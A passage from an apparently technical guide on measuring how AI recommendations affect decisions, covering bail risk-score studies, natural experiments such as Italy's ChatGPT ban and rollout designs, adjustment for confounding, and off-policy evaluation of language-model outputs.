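The method allows judges' decisions to be non-random and to depend on unrecorded facts. It assumes that one case's assignment doesn't influence the next, an assumption Raji and Liu question for this same trial. It also assumes that the score affects defendants only through the choice between bail and bond. Dane County judges can also order drug tests, monitoring or stay-away conditions, which the analysis leaves out. If a high score led a judge to add monitoring to a signature bond, the score could change the defendant's behaviour without changing the recorded decision.

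No arm of the trial used the score alone to set bail, so its performance is only partly known. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that, in 943 cases where the judge did not see the score, the judge's decision matched the PSA recommendation 659 times. In another 195 cases, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge granted a signature bond, so the observed outcome shows whether the harsher recommendation would have been a mistake. In the remaining 89, the judge required cash bail and the PSA would not have, and nobody knows which was right. Assuming first that the judge was right in all 89, and then that the PSA was, gives upper and lower limits on the difference in their performance. Data from the other arm can narrow these limits.

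The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. Access to the score increased the judge's agreement with the PSA by 5.6 points but had no significant effect on false negatives, false positives or total errors. The judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases in both arms.

The PSA alone would have been harsher, with cash bail in about 36% of cases and substantially more false positives. For new violent crime, the results favour the judge alone over the PSA alone if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 0.35 times as bad as a release that leads to such a crime. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63. Below these thresholds, the results don't show which is better, and they don't favour the PSA at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

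Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, and asked it to choose between bail and bond. It too was harsher than the judge and made more errors. The framework can evaluate any system that produces a recommendation for each old case, but this result is limited evidence about the much stronger models available now. The data are also interim, covering about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial.

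### Judges who override the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examine overrides directly, in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges already saw a risk score. Nobody randomized the score. Cases reach judges in a nearly random way, however, so each judge faces a similar mix of defendants. (Other natural experiments of this kind are the subject of the next section.)

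They compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A strict judge will see little misconduct because few defendants are free to commit any, so a raw comparison would make strictness look like skill. If a judge releases 70% of defendants, the fair comparison is with an algorithm that releases the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

The judge detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so their outcomes are missing. Differences between judges help to estimate them. Suppose, with invented figures, that one judge releases 85% of the low-scoring defendants and 14.5% of those released misbehave, while a more lenient judge releases 95% and 15.5% misbehave. Extrapolating linearly to a judge who releases all of them gives 16%. If the first judge releases 70% of all defendants and 18% of those released misbehave, that judge's overrides have raised misconduct by 2 percentage points.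 Angelova and colleagues repeat this for many cutoffs to cover the range of release rates among the judges.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges had similar experience and politics to the rest, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants whose files looked similar, so their advantage apparently came from information outside the files. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which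 someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the sample has only 62 judges, so the top 10% is about six people. The evidence that some judges beat the algorithm is stronger than the evidence about what those judges have in common. The main estimate also assumes that the line continues beyond the most lenient judge and that misconduct is all that judges are trying to prevent. The second assumption is more plausible here than in most settings, because the law requires these judges to consider nothing else. The results were similar with other ways of extending the line and other definitions of misconduct.

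### Why the two bail studies need not conflict

In Wisconsin the judge made fewer mistakes than the algorithm, while in the mid-Atlantic city most judges did worse than the algorithm there. Differences between the places, judges and algorithms could be enough to explain this. But the two studies' methods could also give opposite results on the same data, because only one holds the release rate fixed.

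Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would misbehave if released without a deposit:

| | Must pay cash | Unnecessary bail | Released and misbehaved | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Algorithm at its own cutoff | 40 | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Algorithm at the judge's rate | 20 | 11 | 11 | 22 |

The Wisconsin method compares the first two rows and favours the judge, who makes 28 errors to the algorithm's 32. The method of Angelova and colleagues compares the first row with the third and favours the algorithm, because 11 of the 80 people released under the algorithm misbehave (13.8%), compared with 14 of the 80 released under the judge (17.5%). This algorithm ranks people by risk better than the judge does, but its cutoff is too strict. The PSA's cutoff may also have been too strict, since the PSA recommended cash bail much more often than the judge imposed it, but the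 trial does not show that a looser cutoff would have beaten the judge.

The studies also make different comparisons. The Wisconsin trial's randomized comparison shows that the score did little or nothing to improve judges' decisions. Angelova and colleagues show that judges who could see the score usually did worse than the score alone. A judge could make better decisions with a score than without one and still do worse than the score alone. Angelova and colleagues can't determine whether this happened, because their study has no judges without the score.

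A court that read only the second study might ban overrides. That would stop the harmful ones, but it would also stop the judges whose overrides help and lock in whatever cutoff the algorithm had.

### What to record about each override

If a deployment log already separates what the system produced from what the person saw, these studies suggest that it should also save recommendations nobody saw. Without such records, Ben-Michael and colleagues could not have compared the PSA with a judge deciding alone. When someone did see the recommendation, the log should record when they opened it.

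The log should describe the final decision in enough detail to show partial adherence. For the repayment plan, "did not follow" could mean that a customer did nothing, paid the same amount on different dates, or called the helpline and agreed to another plan. The log should also include related actions, such as a judge's order for drug testing, because advice might affect the outcome through them even if the main decision stays the same.

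Reasons for overrides are useful if people give them at the time, before they know the outcome. A short list of options with room for a comment is enough if it separates "I know something the system doesn't" from "I disagree with the system's estimate" and "I have a different goal". The first reason points to a possible confounder, which the person should name, and the third helps with the omitted payoff problem. People don't always know why they made a decision, so analysts should treat these answers as leads to check.

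The log should also identify the decision-maker, by code if necessary, and record how the case reached that person. Analysts may be able to compare decision-makers, as Angelova and colleagues did, if a rota assigned the cases, but they also need to know if a supervisor sent the hardest cases to the best people. The log should include workload at the time, since a busy shift could explain both a late response to a sepsis alert and a death.

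Finally, the system can record a person's provisional decision before showing its advice. This shows whether someone who agreed with the AI had already reached the same conclusion, and how far someone who overrode it moved from their first answer. But committing to an answer first may make people less willing to change it. A company can test for this effect by collecting provisional decisions in a random share of cases and comparing the final decisions with those in the rest.

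## Using thresholds, rollouts and accidents as natural experiments

Many organizations launch an AI system without a randomized trial, and by the time someone asks whether it helps, everyone may already have it. But sometimes the launch produced nearly random variation. Two defendants may score one point apart but fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, or one worker may get a new tool months before another because the trainers were busy. Researchers call a study that uses such variation a quasi-experiment, or natural experiment.

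### What a before-and-after comparison misses

The easiest way to evaluate a launch is to compare outcomes before and after it, but the difference includes the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. If the repayment company launched its assistant just before tax refunds arrived, more accounts would come up to date even if every customer ignored the plan.

The comparison also fails if the launch changes who gets counted. Suppose doctors at a hospital diagnose sepsis in 100 patients a month, of whom 20 die. A new alert leads them to diagnose another 50 milder cases a month that they used to miss, and 2 of those patients die. Mortality among diagnosed patients falls from 20% to 14.7% (22 of 150), although the same patients would have died without the alert.

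Albright (2025) faced such a change in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. In June 2011, a Kentucky law introduced recommendations for judges setting bail. The same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so some people who would previously have come before a judge no longer did. Albright therefore dropped every case, from before and after the law, involving an offence that now called for a citation.

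### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

If a system gives a recommendation only to cases that score below some cut-off c, cases just below it should closely resemble cases just above it. A regression discontinuity design estimates the jump in outcomes at that point:

effect at the cut-off = lim(s↑c) E[Y | S=s] − lim(s↓c) E[Y | S=s]

The first term is the average outcome as the score S approaches the cut-off from below, and the second is the average as it approaches from above. The design assumes that nothing else affecting the outcome jumps at the cut-off. An analyst can check this by plotting facts fixed beforehand, such as age or past convictions, against the score. A pile-up of cases on one side of the cut-off is also a warning, because it suggests that someone adjusted scores to get the result they wanted.

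Kentucky's risk tool gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. Court officers phoned judges with details of the case and could tell them whether the risk level was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). From June 2011, the law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

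After the law took effect, the rate of lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points higher just below the high-risk cut-off than just above it. But along with the recommendation, the label changed at the cut-off from "moderate" to "high", and the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction rose from about 40% to 60%. A simple threshold design would therefore fail the check that defendants just below and just above the cut-off are otherwise similar.

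Both of these differences already existed before June 2011, when the jump was 6.5 points. Albright subtracts one jump from the other:

(recommendation + label + prior felonies) − (label + prior felonies) = recommendation

12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 points

The study therefore measures how the gap between marginally moderate-risk and marginally high-risk defendants changed after the law. Risk levels were available both before and after, so the study does not compare judges who had an algorithm with judges who had none.

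The law also required judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had not been hearing the levels, the earlier jump would understate the label's effect, and subtracting it would leave part of that effect in the estimate. Albright estimated the size of this error from the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The jump there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had used the levels in about 80% of earlier cases. The label's effect at the high-risk cut-off is then at most 6.5 / 0.8 = 8.1 points, and a fifth of that may remain in the estimate. The recommendation's effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Since 16% of defendants at the cut-off score of 14 received lenient bail, this is a relative increase of 30 to 40%.

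That range allows for uncertainty about the labels but not for chance, and the data from before the law cover less than three months. The score is also coarse because it adds points for yes-or-no answers. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova rejected a threshold design for a child-welfare tool because its inputs were similarly discrete, so cases on either side of a cut-off might differ in important ways. The jump in felony convictions shows that such cases did differ in Kentucky.

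Albright attributes the effect to recommendations shielding judges from blame if a released defendant commits another crime. But judges also had to give a reason for departing from a recommendation, so they may have followed it partly for convenience. The study measures judges' decisions, not whether more defendants then missed court.

### Comparing early and late adopters

Organizations often introduce a tool in stages. A difference-in-differences design compares the change among people who have just received it with the change over the same period among people who have not:

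effect = (after − before, with the tool) − (after − before, without it)

The two groups don't have to start at the same level. The design assumes that, without the tool, their outcomes would have moved in parallel. Analysts check whether the outcomes moved in parallel before the launch, although this can't rule out a divergence that began at the launch.

Albright also uses this design, with high-risk defendants as the comparison group for everyone who scored lower. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. This estimate includes any effect of judges newly hearing the risk levels. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%, for people who faced misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, whom a judge would recognize as low-risk without a label.

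Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, applied the design to 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. A tool built on GPT-3 suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Because the budget was limited and only two people were available to train agents, colleagues on the same team gained access at different times. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021.

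Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 customer issues per hour, while agents who never had it resolved 1.7. But the agents who later got the tool had already been resolving 2.0, so more than a third of the gap existed beforehand. To remove such differences, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + βAIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where yᵢₜ is the productivity of agent i in month t. The term αᵢ absorbs anything constant about the agent, δₜ absorbs anything that affects everyone that month, such as tax season, and Xᵢₜ is the agent's length of service. AIᵢₜ equals 1 once the agent has the tool, and εᵢₜ is what remains unexplained. The estimate of β was 0.30 issues per hour, or 15.2%. Without the controls for individual agents and their experience it was 0.47.

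Managers chose which agents trained first, and they may have favoured those who were about to improve. To check for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues predicted when each agent would get the tool, based on when the agent's team first got it. The estimate rose to 0.55, so they found no sign that managers' choices had inflated the original figure. The company also sent each chat to whichever agent was free, so agents with the tool did not get easier customers.

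### How growing effects bias the usual regression

In a staggered rollout, the regression above can misestimate the assistant's effect if that effect changes over time. In an invented example, two teams of equal size would each solve 50 problems a day without the assistant. Team A gets it in month 2 and Team B in month 3. The assistant adds 1 solved problem a day in a team's first month of use and 5 a day in its second.

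| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 50 | 51 | 55 |
| Team B | 50 | 50 | 51 |

The regression averages two comparisons. Between months 1 and 2, Team A gains 1 and Team B gains nothing, so the estimated effect is 1. Between months 2 and 3, Team B gains 1 while Team A, now the comparison group, gains 4, so the estimated effect is −3. The average is −1, so the assistant appears to do harm even though it helped both teams in every month they used it.

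If the gain had been constant, Team A would not have changed between months 2 and 3, and both comparisons would have been right. Newer methods avoid the problem by comparing new adopters only with people who don't yet have the assistant. Here that leaves only the first comparison, which correctly gives a gain of 1. These methods can't estimate the later gain of 5, because every team has the assistant by month 3.

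Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results from several of these methods. This bias could not have been large in their data, because the gain levelled off after about a month and most agents never got the tool.

### Two studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban

Losing access can also create a natural experiment. On March 31, 2023, OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT handled personal data. Access returned four weeks later. Two studies used the ban to measure how ChatGPT affects programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and they reached opposite conclusions about beginners.

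*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared users in Italy with users in France and Portugal over 16 weeks, in a dataset of 88,022 people. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, output there fell by 6.4% overall and by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users, with no significant change among more experienced users. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared Italy with Austria, France and Spain, using the four working days before the ban and the four after it began. It found that less experienced users in Italy became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban.

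Bonabi and colleagues' estimate for the first week of the ban, which includes all four of those working days, is already a fall of 7.9%. This weakens their suggestion that such a short window misses effects that build up over a project. The choice of comparison countries and the measure of output may matter more. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted every contribution.

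The check on earlier trends is also weaker than it looks. Bonabi and colleagues found no significant difference in trend before the ban, but their estimates for the two earliest weeks put Italian output 6.0% and 6.6% above its relative level just before the ban, differences as large as the main effect. The results for code reviews and discussions are hard to interpret. These activities did not change significantly during the ban but rose to 9.6% above their earlier level once it ended. If ChatGPT encouraged them, they should have fallen during the ban.

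The studies also disagree about what Italians could use instead. Bonabi and colleagues state that no other general-purpose chatbot was available in the three countries they studied, while Kreitmeir and Raschky state that Claude and Bard remained accessible. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, kept working, and some people probably reached ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists such workarounds and the ban's short duration among the limits of this evidence. Workarounds and substitutes would both make ChatGPT's effect look smaller than it was. Even a perfect estimate would measure the effect of suddenly losing a tool that people had built into their work, which may differ from what they gained by adopting it.

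A chatbot's release is harder to use as a natural experiment than a ban because the chatbot stays available and institutions adapt to it. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses where students could easily substitute AI for their own work with courses where they could not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Instructors also changed their policies and grading after the release, and the study treats those changes as ways in which AI may have affected grades. This approach is suited to estimating the release's overall effect on a university, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a student using ChatGPT.

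### Outages and defaults as instruments

An instrument is something that shifts how many people use an AI output but has no other path to the outcome. Random assignment was the instrument in the earlier calculation of the effect on compliers. A default setting can play the same role in that calculation, with Z now marking who gets the default and A who follows the advice:

effect of following = (E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]) / (E[A | Z=1] − E[A | Z=0])

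Suppose a bug makes the repayment assistant open automatically for customers whose surnames begin with A to M, while everyone else has to find it in a menu. In the first group, 50% follow the plan and 52.5% succeed. In the second, 20% follow it and 51% succeed. The formula divides the 1.5-point difference in success by the 0.30 difference in the share following the plan, which gives 5 points, the true effect.

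The data can show whether the default changes how many people follow the plan, but not whether the exclusion restriction holds. For example, the screen that opens might also show the next payment date, which would help customers who ignore the plan. An analyst can check for this among customers who could not have followed the plan, such as those whose type of debt it doesn't cover. If the default raises their success too, it affects the outcome in some way other than through the plan.

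*Generative AI in Action* (2026) uses randomly assigned access to an assistant at Alibaba as an instrument for how much customer-service agents use it, and notes the same risk.

Instruments based on people's past behaviour need more justification. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) predicts which households will use ChatGPT from the websites they visited in 2021. One of its estimates implies that using ChatGPT multiplied a household's total browsing time by about 3.5. An effect that large could mean that browsing time would have changed differently in households with different 2021 habits even without ChatGPT, despite the study's controls for income, age, location and browsing history.

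Outages are appealing instruments because they start suddenly and users don't choose them. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that stock trading fell while ChatGPT was down. Singapore Management University reports that the decline was roughly 10% and that the researchers checked news sources for simultaneous failures of other services. Trading fell more for companies with news just before or during an outage, when investors would have had most use for a chatbot. WashU Olin Business School's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes another study in which, during outages, small investors' trades stopped tracking an AI-based measure of sentiment.

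These results are good evidence that investors were using ChatGPT, but they measure the effect of an outage on a whole market. To calculate the effect per user, researchers would need to know how many investors stopped using a chatbot. Outages may also be more common when demand is high, and if demand peaks on busy trading days, the comparison will understate the fall.

An outage doesn't always show what people would do if they had never had the AI. When the customer-support tool failed, agents who had been using it still finished chats 15 to 25% faster than before they had it. The advantage was small if the failure came a month after adoption and larger after three months, which suggests that agents had learned from the tool's suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that outages were rare and may have coincided with different kinds of chats. But if agents do learn, comparing hours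 with and without suggestions would miss the benefit of what they learned.

### When the software shows the wrong score

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline a tool that scores each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. If the tool predicts an especially high risk that a child will be removed from home, it flags the report, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

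After the launch, the overall share of reports that workers investigated fell from 63% to 57%. The share rose from 65% to 77% for reports with a risk high enough for a flag and fell from 61% to 49% for the rest. A difference-in-differences estimate that uses the rest as the comparison group would be 12 − (−12) = 24 points. But the county can investigate only a limited number of families. If investigating more high-risk reports left less time for others, the tool also caused the fall in the comparison group, and 24 points overstates its effect on high-risk reports.

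The county later discovered a glitch. Some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen scores that were too high or too low. Fogliato and colleagues used these errors to test whether workers followed the score blindly. Their model covers 23,626 reports from before and after the launch:

log-odds of investigation = β₀ + β₁S + β₂M + (β₃ + β₄S + β₅M)D + (β₆·too high + β₇·too low + β₈·flag added + β₉·flag missing)D + controls

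S is the correct score, M is 1 if the report should have had a flag, and D is 1 after the launch. The next four terms mark mistakes in what the worker saw. The controls are the month, the worker and the type of allegation.

β₆ to β₉ can be read as effects of the mistakes only if reports with a wrong score were otherwise as risky as reports with the same correct score. Fogliato and colleagues checked this by trying to predict the errors from the case data. Their predictions were much better than chance, so the glitch had affected some kinds of families more than others.

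When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were 1.7 times as high as when it was correct. Once investigated, these families were also more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened. Apparently, the families were at higher risk than their correct scores indicated and workers noticed this, perhaps because the workers could still see the underlying records.

This shows that workers did not follow the score blindly, but it may still have influenced them. Suppose they would have investigated 80% of these riskier families if the screen had shown the correct score, compared with 60% of families correctly given the lower score. If the mistake reduced the 80% to 70%, workers would still investigate the riskier families more often than the others, but they would investigate 10 fewer in every 100 because of the glitch. When the mistake went the other way and a flag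 appeared in error, workers investigated more often, but there were only 41 such reports and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Choosing a design

The choice depends mostly on how the AI output reached people. Each design estimates an effect only for the cases its variation touches:

| What happened | Design | What to check | Whose effect it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cut-off decided who got advice | Regression discontinuity | Do other traits jump at the cut-off? | Cases close to the cut-off |
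| People gained access at different times | Difference-in-differences | Did the groups move in parallel beforehand? | People who gained access during the study |
| A ban removed access in one place | Difference-in-differences | Were there substitutes or workarounds? | People in that place, including any who never used the tool |
| An outage, default or routing rule shifted use | Instrument | Does it affect the outcome in any other way? | People whose use it shifted |
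| A fault changed what people saw | Comparison of faulty and correct outputs | Can the case data predict the fault? | Cases with the fault |

In the customer-support study, productivity rose by 15% on average. It rose by 36% among the least skilled fifth of agents and did not change significantly among the most skilled, so a company that employs mostly experts should not expect the average gain.

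All of these designs need records that organizations often fail to keep. Kentucky's court data contained only risk levels, so Albright had to rebuild the scores from their components before comparing cases near the cut-off. Allegheny County could not reproduce its glitch, so nobody could work out what scores it would have produced for reports made before the launch. A deployment log should therefore include the exact score, the cut-off in force, the date each person gained access, and the start and end of every outage.

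## Adjusting ordinary logs when nothing was randomized

Many logs contain no experiment, cut-off or staggered launch. An analyst can then only compare people who followed the advice with similar people who didn't, and the result depends on what the log records about them. Suppose the repayment company now adds a column showing whether each customer is organized or strained. The analyst can then get the right answer from the log if they set up the comparison carefully.

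### Setting up the comparison

The analyst first defines the moment of exposure, such as when a customer accepts or dismisses the plan on the screen. A customer who dismisses the plan but signs up in month four still counts as a non-follower.

Next, the analyst keeps only the covariates (the recorded facts used for adjustment) that the company measured before that moment, such as past payments and the size of the debt. The analyst excludes how often the customer opened the assistant afterwards, because following the plan may have changed it.

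The analyst then checks overlap, which holds for organized and strained customers. But suppose the log also included 300 customers whom a court had ordered to follow the plan. Nobody like them went without the plan, so the analyst should drop them, report how many were dropped and why, and state that the estimate doesn't apply to them.

### Three ways to estimate the effect

**Outcome regression** predicts each customer's chance of success twice, once as a follower and once as a non-follower, and averages the difference over everyone. Write X for the covariates and m(a, X) for the predicted success rate of people with covariates X who took action a:

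effect = (1/n) Σ [m(1, Xᵢ) − m(0, Xᵢ)]

With a single yes-or-no covariate, the predictions are the success rates in each group. Half the customers are organized, so the average prediction is (75 + 35) / 2 = 55% with the plan and (70 + 30) / 2 = 50% without it. The difference of 5 points is the true effect.

**Inverse propensity weighting** doesn't model the outcome. It gives more weight to people who did something unusual for their type, since they have to represent all the similar people who did the opposite. With e(X) as the propensity to follow the plan,

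E[Y(1)] ≈ (1/n) Σ AᵢYᵢ / e(Xᵢ)

E[Y(0)] ≈ (1/n) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ / (1 − e(Xᵢ))

| Group | People | Weight | Weighted people | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organized, followed | 4,000 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 5,000 | 3,750 |
| Strained, followed | 1,000 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 5,000 | 1,750 |
| **All who followed** | **5,000** | | **10,000** | **5,500 (55%)** |
| Organized, did not follow | 1,000 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
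| Strained, did not follow | 4,000 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| **All who did not follow** | **5,000** | | **10,000** | **5,000 (50%)** |

Weighting reduces precision. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is the number of equally weighted people who would provide about as much information. For the 5,000 followers it is 3,200, because 1,000 strained followers represent 5,000 people. The 95% interval for the effect runs from about 3 to 7 points.

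**The doubly robust estimator** starts with the regression's prediction and uses weighting to correct it:

E[Y(1)] ≈ (1/n) Σ [m(1, Xᵢ) + Aᵢ(Yᵢ − m(1, Xᵢ)) / e(Xᵢ)]

The doubly robust estimate is right if either the regression or the propensities are right. For example, a regression that ignores customer type predicts a 67% success rate for every follower. That is 2,680 successes among organized followers, who had 3,000, and 670 among strained followers, who had 350. The errors are +320 and −320, and weighting by the correct propensities turns them into +400 and −1,600. They sum to −1,200, or −12 points across 10,000 customers, which lowers the 67% to the correct 55%. If the propensities also ignore customer type, the correction is zero and the 29-point gap returns.

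The correction can also add noise. In Jin and Syrgkanis's summarization benchmark, the correction roughly doubled the typical error of a method trained on a few hundred randomized ratings, from 0.084 to 0.161 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it reduced the error of a method trained on 20,000 logged ratings from 0.048 to 0.039.

### How much bias a rough proxy leaves

All three methods assume that the log records every confounder, but more often it has only a proxy. Suppose the company doesn't know which customers are organized, but does know which ones paid by direct debit last year. Suppose also that 80% of organized customers and 20% of strained ones paid this way, and that these percentages are the same for customers who later followed the plan and those who didn't.

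| | Followed | Did not follow | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct debit | 2,470 of 3,400 (72.6%) | 800 of 1,600 (50.0%) | 22.6 points |
| No direct debit | 880 of 1,600 (55.0%) | 1,100 of 3,400 (32.4%) | 22.6 points |

The adjusted estimate is 22.6 points, so adjustment removed only about a quarter of the 24-point bias. Even among customers who paid by direct debit, 94% of the followers are organized, compared with 50% of the non-followers. A proxy that was right for 95% of customers would still give an estimate of 11.4 points, more than twice the true effect. The overlap check looks fine in both cases. The next section covers ways to judge how large such a hidden bias could be.

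### Adjustments that create bias

Adjusting for something the advice changed can hide the advice's effect, much as adjustment hid part of the harm of smoking in the British COVID-19 study. Suppose the plan helps organized customers only by persuading more of them to set up automatic payments. With the plan, 60% set them up, and without it, 50% do. Customers with automatic payments succeed 95% of the time and the others 45%, so the plan raises success from 70% to 75%. But if the analyst compares followers and non-followers who pay in the same way, both groups succeed 95% of the time with automatic payments and 45% without, so the plan appears to have no effect.

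Conversations produce many variables like this. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a hypothetical experiment that randomly assigns people to a civil or a rude chatbot. A therapist calms the rude chatbot down, while an internet troll insults it and the exchange escalates. An analyst who compares people by how rude their conversation became is partly comparing therapists with trolls, even though the experiment randomized the chatbot.

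Another mistake is to adjust for a common effect of two causes, which statisticians call a collider. Suppose the plan has no effect, and 20% of 1,000 followers and 20% of 1,000 non-followers lose their jobs. Success is 70% for people who keep their jobs and 20% for people who lose them. Everyone who follows the plan or loses a job phones the helpline, and nobody else does. An analyst who studies only callers will find that 60% of followers succeed, compared with 20% of non-followers, because every non-follower who phoned had lost a job.

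Restricting the data to people who remain until a later date can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose there are two similar groups of 1,000 customers, and only one group gets the plan. Without the plan, 300 accounts close by month three, and 500 of the remaining 700 succeed. With the plan, only 200 close. The 100 accounts it keeps open are less likely to succeed than the other 700, and only half of them do, for a total of 550 successes out of 800. The plan has raised success from 50% to 55% of all customers, but among accounts still open at month three it seems to lower success from 71% to 69%.

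Using only covariates from before the exposure prevents most of these mistakes, but not all, because an earlier variable can also be a collider. For example, some customers may have phoned the helpline last year because they like to plan, which also makes them likely to follow the advice, and others because they were ill, which also makes them likely to fail.

### The randomness in a language model's output

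Language models offer a source of random variation that human decisions don't. A model writes a response by repeatedly drawing a token, which is a word or part of a word, from probabilities it has just calculated. The probability of a whole response y in context x is the product

π(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Given the full context and the model, the user can't influence which response is sampled, so the response is as good as randomized, with propensity π. The full context includes hidden instructions, retrieved documents and anything the system remembers about the user.

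These propensities make it possible, in principle, to estimate how a new policy would have performed by using an old policy's logs. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. A policy here is a rule that sets the probability of each response in each context. The estimate reweights the logged outcomes:

value of new policy ≈ (1/n) Σ wᵢYᵢ, where wᵢ = π_new(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Suppose an assistant gives a long answer 20% of the time and a short one 80% of the time. Long answers succeed 54% of the time and short ones 50%. A new policy would give the long answer 60% of the time. Long answers therefore get a weight of 3 and short ones a weight of 0.5, so the new policy's estimated success rate is 0.2 × 3 × 54 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 50 = 52.4%. The method requires overlap, meaning that the old policy must sometimes have given each response that the new one might give.

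Users interfere with this randomness by choosing the model and by asking for another answer when they dislike the first. Suppose half of all drafts mention a payment date. If organized customers regenerate once when the date is missing and strained customers accept the first draft, the final answer will mention a date for 75% of organized customers and 50% of strained ones. An analyst can avoid this imbalance by treating the first response as the exposure. A rephrased prompt is a new context, which the user wrote in reaction to the earlier answer.

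Memory causes a similar problem. If the assistant remembers that a customer keeps a budget, it may write that customer more detailed answers. If the log includes the prompt but not the memory, an analyst may attribute the customer's success to the detailed answers when it came from budgeting. Even with a complete log, sampling randomizes only individual responses, not the whole conversation.

Almost every context is unique, so an analyst usually can't find a second person who typed the same words and received a different answer. The analyst has to rely on the model's own output probabilities instead.

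### Why weights for whole texts explode

The weight for a whole response is a product of one ratio per token, and its variance grows exponentially with the response's length (*VESPO*, 2026). *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) measured these ratios between a model's first-turn and second-turn policies on competition mathematics. The average log ratio was 0.13 per token, a factor of about 1.14, but 142 per response, a factor of about 10⁶².

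When weights are very uneven, a few cases determine most of the estimate. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports such weights for a language-model policy and 500 patients' records. The effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight, even after a cap had changed 47% of the step-by-step ratios. Capping is a common remedy, but *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) notes that it reduces variance by introducing bias.

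Evening out the weights doesn't solve the problem either. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared five language-model policies on 4,961 prompts. Their method of stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size from less than 1% of the data to more than 80%, yet it picked the better of two policies only 47% of the time, which is about chance. The old model had seldom written the kind of response the new ones typically write, and reweighting can't supply the missing examples. Recalculated probabilities were also unreliable. With them, a clone of the original policy kept only 26% of the effective sample size, when it should have kept 100%. This is a good reason to save the probabilities when the system generates a response.

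Landesberg and Narayan got much better results, 94% correct on average, by having each policy answer the prompts afresh and scoring the answers with an AI judge calibrated against a small set of more expensive labels. But those labels came from GPT-5, not from users, and no customer acted on the fresh answers. For a six-month outcome, this method replaces the outcome with a prediction of it. *OTROPE* (2026) discusses a doubly robust version that corrects an AI judge's scores with human ratings of the old model's responses, which requires using the weights again.

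The problem is worse for agents that take many steps. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, found weights spanning roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude in tasks such as online shopping. They used several methods to rank agents, then ran the agents to find the true ranking. Rank correlation with the true ranking averaged −0.61 for importance weighting and −0.15 for a doubly robust estimator. Their method, which lets the agent act in a learned simulation of the environment, averaged 0.82. This result is promising but imprecise, since most tests ranked only five versions of one agent and one confidence interval ran from −0.91 to 1.

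### Replacing texts with features

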